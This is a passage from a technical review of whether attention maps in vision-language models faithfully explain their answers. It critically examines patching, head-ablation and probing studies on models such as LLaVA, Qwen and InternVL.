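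The choice of question pairs makes this conclusion unreliable. Zhang required the two questions to have different correct answers, to avoid just copying over the right answer. Suppose a photograph contains a chair and the model wrongly says it doesn't. The correct answer is "yes", so the donor question's correct answer must be "no". The donor's hidden states then support the answer the model is already giving, but the patch counts as a success only if the model switches to "yes", so even a layer that fully controlled the answer would fail the test.

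A fair test needs a patch that should produce a specific new answer. Zhang could have started from a correct "yes", inserted states from a correct "no", and checked which layers changed the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used a patch of this kind. Transferring the outputs of 16 heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases. Random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%, so the number of heads and their depth can't explain the effect.

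*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses another kind of control in a vision model, with replacements that match the original edit's size and position but have no relation to what the model computed.

Zhang used a control like this for the study's one exception, a head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 26% of errors in one sample and 32% in another. Patching in random noise of the same size corrected 14%, and patching in zeros corrected 10%, so some of the effect probably comes from disrupting the head. Patching a different head in the same layer corrected none, which is good evidence that this head is unusual. It puts 96% of its attention on its own position and 0.3% on the image, so an attention map would not show that it affects the answer.

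Zhang cites 12,600 more patched runs on single heads in Qwen, none of which succeeded. But the stated numbers of layers, tokens, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, so it isn't clear how many heads the test covered. In any case, more runs don't strengthen the evidence if every pair has the same flaw.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, provide better support for the idea that VLMs fail to use evidence they contain. They trained probes, small classifiers that detect information in hidden states, on the image tokens of the object in question. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors about color, material and shape, and in 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probes had found evidence as where they had not.

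### When restoring the image tokens stops helping

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, avoided the problem with Zhang's pairs by patching from a clean copy of the same photograph. They blurred, darkened or added noise to the photograph and kept the cases where the model's answer changed from right to wrong. Then they restored the image tokens' clean hidden states at one layer and checked whether the right answer came back.

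In seven VLMs, restoring the image tokens recovered 92% to 100% of the answers at the first layer tested but only 0% to 2% at the last. Restoring all the tokens after the image recovered 1% to 3% at the first layer tested and 99% to 100% at the last.

The table gives the layer at which each kind of restoration crossed the halfway mark in three of the models. The last column comes from knockouts on clean images that blocked all attention to the image from later tokens, starting at a given layer and continuing through the rest of the model. It shows the earliest starting layer at which half of the answers that needed the image survived. Fractional layer numbers are estimates between layers.

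| Model | Layers | Restoring text works from | Restoring the image works until | Blocking the image is mostly harmless from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 |

Between the two restoration layers, either clean image tokens or clean text tokens were usually enough on their own. This band was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA and 4.4 in Gemma. Damaging only the image tokens there does little harm, but they may still contain useful information.

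Bhutani and colleagues also show that two seemingly independent experiments can be the same. Inserting clean text states into the damaged run at some layer combines damaged image states with clean text states. Inserting damaged image states into the clean run at that layer produces the same combination. So "the text tokens are sufficient" and "the image tokens are not necessary" are a single finding here, and neither can confirm the other.

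In LLaVA, the knockout and the restoration gave almost the same layer. This knockout blocked both the direct route and the question's access to the image, so the model could get nothing more from the image tokens from that layer on. In Gemma, the two layers were more than four apart, although the gap was uncertain for one of the three types of damage and did not appear on a second benchmark. If the gap is real, Gemma no longer needed the image tokens by layer 22 of a clean run but could still use them several layers later when the text was damaged.

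These experiments used multiple-choice questions, which seem to favor the text route. They don't show that image tokens lose their influence at the same depth when a model names an object without a list of options. Salazar and colleagues' patching suggests that the tokens then keep their influence into later layers.

Bhutani and colleagues ranked image tokens by multiplying the difference between their clean and damaged states by the gradient of the clean answer. In the four models with an image encoder where they tried this, restoring the 12 to 23 top-ranked tokens in the encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. It took about 89 to 200 randomly chosen tokens to do the same. The top-ranked tokens overlapped little with those that had unusually large hidden states, so they were mostly not the kind that becomes an attention sink.

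One would want this kind of result from an attention map, but the ranking uses gradients and a clean copy of the photograph instead of attention weights. Restoring every token corrected the answer in only 14% to 20% of all the cases tested, a total that includes cases where the damage had not changed the answer.

A probe can still read information from image tokens after those tokens have stopped affecting the answer. At layer 24 of LLaVA, restoring all the image tokens recovered no answers, yet a probe on the image tokens of damaged photographs still had 79% of its accuracy on clean photographs. A bright patch in an attention map from that layer could therefore contain recognizable information about the right object but have no effect on the answer.

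## Do a few attention heads give maps that matter causally?

Averaging over heads can hide the few that highlight the right object, as Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If a few heads do most of the visual processing, their maps may be faithful even where the average map isn't. Researchers look for such heads either by picking those whose maps look right or by disabling or patching heads to see which ones change the output.

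A head can meet one criterion without meeting the other. For example, it may attend to a cup even though later layers don't use its output. The head Zhang patched in InternVL3 affected the answer while hardly attending to the image.

Kang and colleagues, for example, choose localization heads by how their attention maps look. As Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, the selection rule uses spatial entropy, which is low when a head's attention is concentrated in one part of the image. The heads selected most often across a set of examples become the localization heads. An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to draw a box around the object. But a head's attention can be concentrated on the wrong object, and the rule doesn't test whether the head affects the answer.

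### Heads that attend to the labeled box

Park and colleagues chose heads by their maps and then disabled them. They gave VLMs an image and a description of one object in it, and asked for the coordinates of a box around that object. They scored each head by the share of its attention that went from the answer tokens to the image tokens inside the correct box, averaged over the answer tokens and 200 examples.

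The top 20 heads, called visual retrieval heads, make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads in the four main models. Disabling a head means setting its output to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO, a standard set of such descriptions.

| Model | Nothing disabled | 20 random heads | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
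| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling the top five heads lowered accuracy by 7 points, and disabling the top ten lowered it by 77, so the heads appear to be partly redundant. With all 20 heads disabled, the models still wrote valid boxes, but mostly in the wrong place. In seven other VLMs, accuracy fell to between 5% and 21%, while disabling random heads lowered it by at most 8 points.

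This is strong evidence that the heads matter for the task, but weaker evidence about their maps, because disabling a head also removes what it reads from the text. The random heads also match the retrieval heads in number but not in depth. In the four models in the table, the retrieval heads all lie between layers 14 and 24, whereas a random head can come from any layer. A stricter control would disable heads in the same layers, choosing ones that attend to the image just as much but outside the box.

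### Heads chosen by their effect

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* ranks heads by their effect, whatever their maps look like. For 50 photographs, the researchers patched one head at a time from a run on the original into a run on a copy with the object erased, and calculated a mediation score:

(P(erased) − P(patched)) / (P(erased) − P(original))

P is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. If perplexity is 6 for the erased copy, 2 for the original and 5 after the patch, the head's score is 1/4, meaning the patch closed a quarter of the gap.

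The researchers calculated these scores for two tasks: drawing a box around the object (localization) and saying whether it was there (classification). Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the two LLaVA-1.5 models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5-8B.

The two tasks shared 20 of their top 50 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 18 in InternVL3.5-8B. The overlap in LLaVA-1.5-7B is larger than chance would produce, although the paper calls the two sets largely distinct. Two random sets of 50 from that model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three, or about 13 if every important head lay in the same six layers. Among the top ten heads, however, the tasks share only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

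Removing the heads with the highest localization scores lowered localization accuracy far more than removing heads with scores near zero. This is a weaker test than a comparison with random heads, because the near-zero heads had already been ranked as unimportant. Removing the classification heads also badly damaged localization. The paper concludes that the models identify an object before they locate it, but some of the damage could come from removing heads that both tasks share.

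For each of seven types of yes/no question from GQA, the V-SEAM study by Wang and colleagues took the ten most helpful and the ten most misleading heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. These are the average accuracies:

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Disable ten random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Disable the ten helpful heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
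| Disable the ten misleading heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |

Three heads in LLaVA's last three layers were among the ten most misleading for every type of question. The roles of other heads depended on the type of question. For example, one head in the first layer helped with questions about objects but misled the model on questions about relations between them. A head's map may therefore need to be weighted differently for different types of question.

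### Important heads whose maps show little

On questions about animals, LLaVA's helpful heads put 84% of their attention inside the object's box, and its misleading heads put 7% there. Wang and colleagues don't give a figure for random heads, so it's unclear how unusual either number is. Disabling the misleading heads changed LLaVA's average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for the helpful ones, so keeping only the heads that highlight the object would discard the group with the larger effect.

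Some important heads work by reading text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tested Qwen3-VL-8B on strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The binding heads, as the paper calls them, are the 16 heads whose outputs carried the predicted answer in the patching experiment described earlier. At the word "star", they match the shape to the panel that contains it. Another 16, the relay heads, carry the panel's location from that word to the colon after "Answer", where the model produces the letter.

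To test the relay heads, the researchers blocked the heads' attention from the colon to all text tokens. The model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads from the same layers. So the relay heads' attention to text was essential, and a map of their attention to the image would leave it out.

Even when a head attends to the image, the amount of attention may not show what the head contributes. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five VLMs recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what color the strawberry is "here" or what color a strawberry "usually" is. The models answered the "usually" question correctly at least 91% of the time with ordinary pictures, but only 18% to 56% of the time with recolored ones, because they often named the color in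 the picture.

Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, 73 to 212 per model. They swapped one head's output at the last token between the two questions and measured how far this moved the model from one color towards the other. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads had unusually large effects, including some that pushed the answer the opposite way. The main group contained 8 to 24 heads, depending on the model.

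Setting the main group's outputs to zero switched 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers to the color in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers to the usual color. The published comparison doesn't include disabling randomly chosen heads. The closest thing to a control is the smaller group of heads that pushed answers in the opposite direction, and disabling it changed at most 19% of the "usually" answers.

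In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image for the "here" question. In PaliGemma, they gave the image most of their attention for both questions, and the average share was almost the same. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma's heads pass on different content for each question from the tokens they attend to. Their comparison covers only the total attention on the image, so the heads could have attended to different parts of it for each question. But in PaliGemma, this total doesn't show whether an answer came from the image or from memory.

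The number of maps a person would need to inspect also varies by model. Disabling one head in PaliGemma 3B changed 59% of the "usually" answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling the strongest head changed only 9%, and most of the answers that changed when the whole group was disabled did not change when any one head was disabled alone.

### Do the two criteria pick the same heads?

The best comparison comes from the heads that read the letter in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. The paper
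copied each head's query at the colon from a run in which the answer was in a different panel, and ranked heads by how strongly this pushed the model towards that panel's letter. Copying the queries of the top 32 heads together changed the answer to that letter in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads from the same layers.

Another test blocked all attention to the image except from the word "star" and from these 32 heads at the colon. The model kept its answer in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads had access instead of these 32. This is unusually direct evidence that where a few heads attend can determine the answer. The heads were not strictly necessary, though, because the tokens between "star" and the colon also contained information about the letter that the model could use.

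Gandikota and Bau had earlier chosen "gaze heads" by watching where heads attended while a model described comic strips. Of the 32 heads chosen by effect, 23 are among the top 100 on that earlier list. About three would be expected by chance, so the two criteria largely agree. But the heads chosen by effect worked better. Copying the queries of all 100 attention-chosen heads redirected 64.2% of answers. When the researchers gave heads the content of a different image, the model answered with the letter from that image in 93.7% of cases for the 32 heads and 50.0% for the 100.

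The comparison favors the smaller set, because the researchers chose those heads using the same kind of letter puzzle used in the test. Comic strips also require a model to describe characters, colors and moods, so heads chosen on them may do things the puzzle doesn't require.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of good-looking map researchers look for also matters. In all four main models, disabling localization heads damaged the predicted boxes less than disabling the same number of visual retrieval heads. Here too the test favored one side, the retrieval heads, because Park and colleagues scored them while the model was writing boxes.

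They also scored heads by attention from the prompt instead of from the answer. Disabling the top 20 heads by this score in Qwen3-VL-8B left accuracy at 51.1%, compared with 20.4% for the top 20 by attention from the answer. With 50 heads disabled, accuracy was slightly lower for the prompt ranking (7.2%) than for the answer ranking (9.3%). Scoring by attention from the prompt therefore also picks out heads that matter, but ranks some of them lower, which makes it hard to call either set the definitive set of heads that locate objects.

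### Other questions and other models

A head that matters only for writing box coordinates would be of little use for explaining ordinary answers. Park and colleagues therefore disabled the 20 heads they had found on RefCOCO on seven other benchmarks, including tests of attributes, spatial relations, counting and visual math. Accuracy fell by 9 to 41 percentage points, while disabling random heads changed it by less than 5 points. They conclude that the heads find whatever part of the image the text refers to. But the results would be similar if the heads carried visual information more generally, or if they mattered for text too. Disabling them on questions without images could rule out the last possibility.

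The positions of these heads seem to come from the language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share 15 of their top 20 retrieval heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, another such pair, share 18. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. When Park and colleagues disabled the heads in LLaVA-NeXT at positions they had found in Magma-8B, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%, almost as low as when they disabled LLaVA-NeXT's own top 20. Someone studying a new VLM could therefore start with the heads already found in another VLM that uses the same language model.

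The heads that determine whether a model answers from the picture or from its own knowledge are largely the same on other material. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole selection on odd scenes, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, and in each model they found at least 83% of the main group again. Disabling the newly selected heads changed 38% to 59% of answers based on knowledge and 4% to 14% of answers based on the picture. These effects are smaller than with the recolored objects, and they rest on only 17 to 33 scenes per model.

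Other heads are more specialized. When the researchers replaced the letters in the panels with shapes or drawings, the heads that read the answer were partly different, although the binding heads that matched shapes also worked when the question named a color. Wang and colleagues likewise found that helpful heads mostly differed between questions about objects, attributes and relations, while misleading heads recurred across these question types.

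### What the selection rule builds in

If researchers choose heads by how much attention the heads give to labeled boxes, maps from those heads will highlight labeled objects, at least on similar images. Park and colleagues show examples in which the average map of all heads highlights the right object, and so does the map of the top 20. When they leave those 20 out, the highlight largely disappears from the average. The examples show that the average map isn't always noisy. But the disappearance follows almost directly from how they chose the heads, so it isn't independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

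Selecting heads by labeled boxes also brings back the problem of plausibility. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a head that attended to the drainage tube would score poorly against a box around the fluid, so the rule would not select the one head whose map explained the answer.

The drop in accuracy isn't circular in the same way, because Park and colleagues selected the heads on 200 images and tested them on others. But they also chose their scoring rule by comparing how much damage each version's top heads did, which could have exaggerated the effect in the four models used for that comparison. This is a minor worry, because the drops were equally large in the seven models they added later.

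Choosing heads by their effect doesn't require a box, but it can still inflate the results. Wang and colleagues chose their heads on the same GQA questions they used to measure the benefit. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the misleading ones raised LLaVA's accuracy on those questions by 4.8 points. With the same heads and settings, the gain was 0.8 to 1.8 points on the three parts of POPE and 1.1 to 1.9 points on COCO-QA, another set of questions about photographs. On POPE, the model also correctly said "yes" to more of the objects that were present, so some of the gain may have come from the model saying "yes" more readily. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* avoids reusing data by ranking heads on 200 pairs of runs, choosing how many to keep on another 100 and reporting results on 500 more.

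Testing heads on separate data doesn't remove the influence of the comparison used to select them. Lietzow and colleagues selected their main group of heads by changing the question and keeping the picture the same. They conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a few special heads to answer from memory. As a check, they selected a second group by changing the picture and keeping the question the same. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, disabling this second group changed 40.6% of the "here" answers and only 1.4% of the "usually" answers, the reverse of the original pattern. The pattern also reversed in LLaVA-NeXT (32.1% and 3.8%), but not in PaliGemma.

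Lietzow and colleagues stress that even 40.6% is well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment, so answers based on the picture still look harder to disrupt. But heads selected by changing the question may include many that respond to the word "usually" and few that read the color. They acknowledge that their main result may partly reflect how the models handle the two prompts. They propose combining both questions with both versions of each picture to see which heads have an extra effect when the picture conflicts with the model's knowledge.

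## Does attention to the right region produce the right answer?

An attention map can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. A model might base its answer entirely on a red cup and still call the cup orange. A map that is bright on the cup and dark everywhere else would then be faithful, and it could help a developer find the mistake. But people tend to trust what a model says about an object when they see a map like this, and here it would mislead them about whether the answer was correct.

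### Focused maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues call this trust the Attention–Confidence Assumption and tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiments with the same main figures, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence.

The researchers averaged each layer's attention over heads and answer tokens, kept the most attended patches, and counted the clusters those patches formed. They also calculated the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches get most of the attention. Their 3,090 items consisted of 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation between the number of clusters and answer correctness was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). The correlation between entropy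 and correctness was −0.012, also indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against treating a focused map as a sign of a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about attention to the *right* region, because neither measure depends on where the attention falls. A single tight cluster on the wrong object counts as perfectly focused. On the 1,000 counting questions, a single cluster may be a bad sign. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed the three clusters one would hope for, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability.

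Combining different kinds of question could also hide a relationship between attention and correctness. Mann and colleagues examined 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers on POPE and found that about 15% had ideal-looking attention. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but denied that there was one. About 22% of correct answers had scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. But combining questions can't be the full explanation, because both measures also performed at chance on POPE alone.

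Attention sinks may also have affected the measures. LLaVA's attention sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then hardly changes for about 28 layers, which Mann and colleagues interpret as the model locking onto visual features early. Layer 2 is also where Kang and colleagues first saw the extreme values that mark image sinks. If sinks cause the sharpening, the measures partly record how much attention the sinks receive, which has no obvious reason to predict correct answers.

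Mann and colleagues compared several ways of telling right answers from wrong ones on POPE. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
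| Classifier trained on attention maps from all layers | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The attention classifier received the full attention maps from all 32 of LLaVA's layers, so it could use where the attention fell as well as how focused it was. Its score of 0.725 shows that attention contains some information about correctness, though not in a form a person could read off a heat map. The classifier may also have learned which kinds of picture LLaVA tends to get wrong, in which case its score would be weak evidence about how LLaVA used its attention.

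The hidden-state classifier did much better in two of the models, but on VQA v2 and TextVQA, PaliGemma's probability for its own answer was a better predictor than the classifier. The scores for the 90 open-ended questions need checking. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* lists the same three scores for them as for POPE, including 0.738 for PaliGemma, while the other paper lists 0.834 for PaliGemma.

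Mann and colleagues take the drop in accuracy in their deletion test as proof that attention is causally necessary in LLaVA and PaliGemma. But neither paper reports the effect of masking a random 30% of patches, although both use random controls when disabling individual neurons. Accuracy would probably have dropped somewhat whichever patches they masked.

Even in a well-controlled test, covering the right object could lower a model's accuracy when attention to that object has zero correlation with correctness. Suppose a model attends to the right object in every question but misjudges it in one question out of five. Covering the object would make many of its answers wrong. But its attention would be equally good for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't predict which answers were right.

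### Attention to the evidence behind a wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured where attention falls, using images in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. In the deeper layers of VLMs from several families, patches inside the marked region received much more attention than patches outside it, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one example, the deeper layers attended to the correct region, but the model's answer mentioned a "nano receiver" that wasn't in the picture, probably because the phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in training text.

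If attention usually reaches the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, that helps explain why it predicts correctness so poorly.

However, the word "seeing" goes beyond what the experiment measured. Attention to a line of small print doesn't show that the image tokens there represent the right letters, or that the attention heads passed that information on. The result is also an average over many questions, so in some of the errors the model may not have attended to the evidence at all.

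Liu and colleagues use these maps to improve answers. They use about 100 examples with marked regions to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches those regions. For a new question, they average the attention from those layers, remove isolated bright patches, smooth the result and use it to highlight part of the picture. The model then answers again from the highlighted picture. They report better accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training.

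The improvement suggests that attention can fall on a useful part of the picture even when the first answer is wrong. It doesn't show what caused the first error, because the second run uses a different picture. Highlighting, like the blurred backgrounds in *R³Sieve*, may simply make the object easier to recognize.

### Was the right information there to use?

Veikherman and colleagues probe for unused evidence in questions about an object's color, material or shape. For a yellow car, they apply the logit lens to each image token inside the car's box and count how many of the other color words rank below "yellow". They repeat this at every layer, and a small classifier uses the results to decide whether evidence for "yellow" is present.

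They also tried using attention for the same purpose, with mixed results. Attention from the object's name in the question distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Judging whether the object had a particular property was harder:

| Method | Model | Color | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
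| Attention from the property's name | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the property's name | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Ranking of words in the image tokens | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of words in the image tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Attention indicated an object's location very well but its appearance much less well. A map can therefore highlight the right car and give little indication of whether the model will call it yellow.

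The estimate that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors occurred despite usable evidence depends on the classifier being right. To get a more cautious figure, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and checked how often the classifier then found no evidence. Their published figures imply that this happened about 69% of the time. If the classifier also finds no evidence in at least 69% of the errors that truly lack it, we can estimate how many errors those are. The classifier found no evidence in 15.6% of all errors, so at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, lacked evidence, and at least 77.5% had it.

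The argument could fail if noise is a poor substitute for missing evidence. An image token that represents a banana might favor the word "yellow" whether or not it contains information about this banana's color. Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers, because the researchers merged the dataset's labels into a short list of options, counting beige objects as white, for example, and octagonal ones as triangular.

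They then increased attention from every text token to the object's box in every layer. This strengthened both the direct route and the text route, whereas boosting only the last token's attention would strengthen only the direct route. The edit corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of the other errors.

The 12% correction rate is unimpressive, since replacing each wrong color with another option at random would correct 10% of the color errors. The 25.2% rate for errors with detectable evidence more strongly suggests that attention to the object can help. But the model may already have been closer to answering these questions correctly, in which case almost any useful change would correct them more often than other errors. About three quarters of them remained wrong even with extra attention on exactly the right object.

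### Moving attention without adding any

Increasing attention to an object changes both how much attention the image gets and where in the image that attention falls. Guo and colleagues separated these two effects in models that generate a series of vectors, called latent tokens, before answering. With two of the three training methods they studied, the model's attention to the image was much more concentrated while it generated these vectors than while it wrote the answer. They wanted to know whether this concentrated attention was useful.

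They chose questions from V*, the benchmark about small details, that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but incorrectly without them. They then removed the latent tokens and edited the answer tokens' attention in the layers where the difference in concentration was greatest. They kept the total attention on the image the same and changed only its distribution over the patches. They tried three distributions: one copied from the latent tokens, one equally concentrated but in random places, and one on the patches that contained the target. The table shows how many of the questions the model then answered correctly.

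| Model | Copied from latent tokens | Random places | On the target | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 47% | 42% | 60% | 45 |
| MVH-RL | 39% | 33% | 56% | 18 |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 36% | 33% | 49% | 78 |

In each model, the copied attention led to only one or two more correct answers than attention on random places, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. So there is no good evidence that the model's own choice of location was useful, though with so few questions the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Attention on the target did 16 to 23 points better than attention on random places, which suggests that location matters, but the paper gives no confidence interval for that comparison.

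Directing attention to random places corrected a third or more of the answers, partly because every answer was wrong before the edit, so any change could only help. A model guessing among four options would get 25% right, and one that always dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three would get 33%. Random places did little better than that. Applying the same edits to questions the model already answered correctly would show how many answers they spoil, but Guo and colleagues don't report this. Another analysis in the paper counts only 18, 7 and 48 V* questions of the kind tested here, which makes the sample harder to assess.

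Even with attention on the target, 40% to 51% of the answers stayed wrong. One possible reason is that the edit came too late. It affected only the answer tokens, and only in late layers, when the question tokens may already have collected their visual information. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention can't fully account for the benefit of latent tokens.

### Is too little attention to the image the problem?

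Many methods for reducing hallucination increase attention to the image, on the theory that the model doesn't use the image enough. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* tests a different explanation, that too much attention goes to the tokens before the image, which include the start token and the system message. These system tokens often receive over 70% of the attention, much of it because of attention sinks. Taking attention from them could reduce hallucination even if none of it goes to the image.

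The experiments used six benchmarks made of paired questions, where the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. On three of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" more than 90% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". The main edits applied to the last eight of its 32 layers. These are the accuracies on BEAF, a benchmark that asks about objects in photographs, some of which an editor has removed:

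| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 83.7% |
| Boost image attention with PAI, an existing method | 83.0% |
| Double the attention weights on the image | 85.7% |
| Move attention from the text to the image and system tokens | 85.6% |
| Remove attention to the system tokens without moving it | 84.4% |
| Move attention from the system tokens to the image and text | 88.4% |

Moving attention away from the system tokens worked best on five of the six benchmarks. Removing that attention without moving it elsewhere did little, which fits the earlier finding that a sink's content matters less than the weight it takes from other tokens.

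The researchers then moved attention to one group at a time. Moving it from the system tokens to the text generally helped most, followed by moving it from the system tokens to the image. Moving it from the text to the image helped least. So the bias can't come only from too little attention to the image.

But the choice of layers may have reduced the measured effect of attention to the image. Bhutani and colleagues found that blocking all attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B was mostly harmless from about layer 10 onward, so extra attention to the image may have had little left to contribute by layer 25. The experiment doesn't rule out a shortage of image attention in earlier layers.

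The exception was MME, where the edit reduced the number of "yes" answers without improving accuracy. The paper suggests that many MME questions, such as those about landmarks or films, require an overall impression of the image, while the other benchmarks depend on small differences. On this view, too much attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a rough summary of its input.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters when a model answers "yes" too often. On Winoground, which tests whether captions match images, moving attention from the system tokens more than doubled paired accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers correct. Always answering "yes" scores 0% on this measure and guessing at random scores 25%, so a model can raise its score by answering "no" more often, without using the image any better. Both strategies score 50% on ordinary accuracy if half the correct answers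 are "yes", so the increase in ordinary accuracy on BEAF is better evidence of a real improvement.

When an edit moves attention from the system tokens to the text, the weights on the image stay the same in the first layer the edit affects. That layer's attention map is therefore identical before and after the edit, even if the answer changes from "yes" to "no". When the answer does change, the map can't explain the original "yes", because the map leaves out the attention that caused that answer.

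### What does a corrected answer prove?

Suppose a model says that a red cup is brown, and the attention map highlights the wooden table under it. A researcher then moves the attention to the cup, and the answer becomes "red". This shows that attention to the cup can produce the right answer. Like any edit that moves attention, though, it doesn't show that "brown" came from the table, because the model might have guessed a common color for cups.

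The researcher could test whether "brown" came from the table by blocking attention to the table in the original run, with a matched control, and checking whether "brown" becomes less likely. Recoloring the table green would be more informative, because the answer should change to "green" if the color came from the table.

An edit that fails to correct an answer doesn't show that the attention map is unfaithful either. Mann and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster on the dog, but the model answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. Moving attention to the dog was unlikely to help, since it was already there. The map might be faithful if the model based its answer on the dog's neck but failed to recognize the collar. It might also be too coarse, because high attention on the dog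 doesn't show that the collar contributed to the answer.

PaliGemma gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%, so the output showed the model's uncertainty, which the map did not. Covering the collar would help distinguish the two explanations. If "No" became more likely, the collar had been making "Yes" more likely, but not enough to change the answer. If the probability stayed the same, the collar had probably not affected the answer, however bright the dog was on the map.
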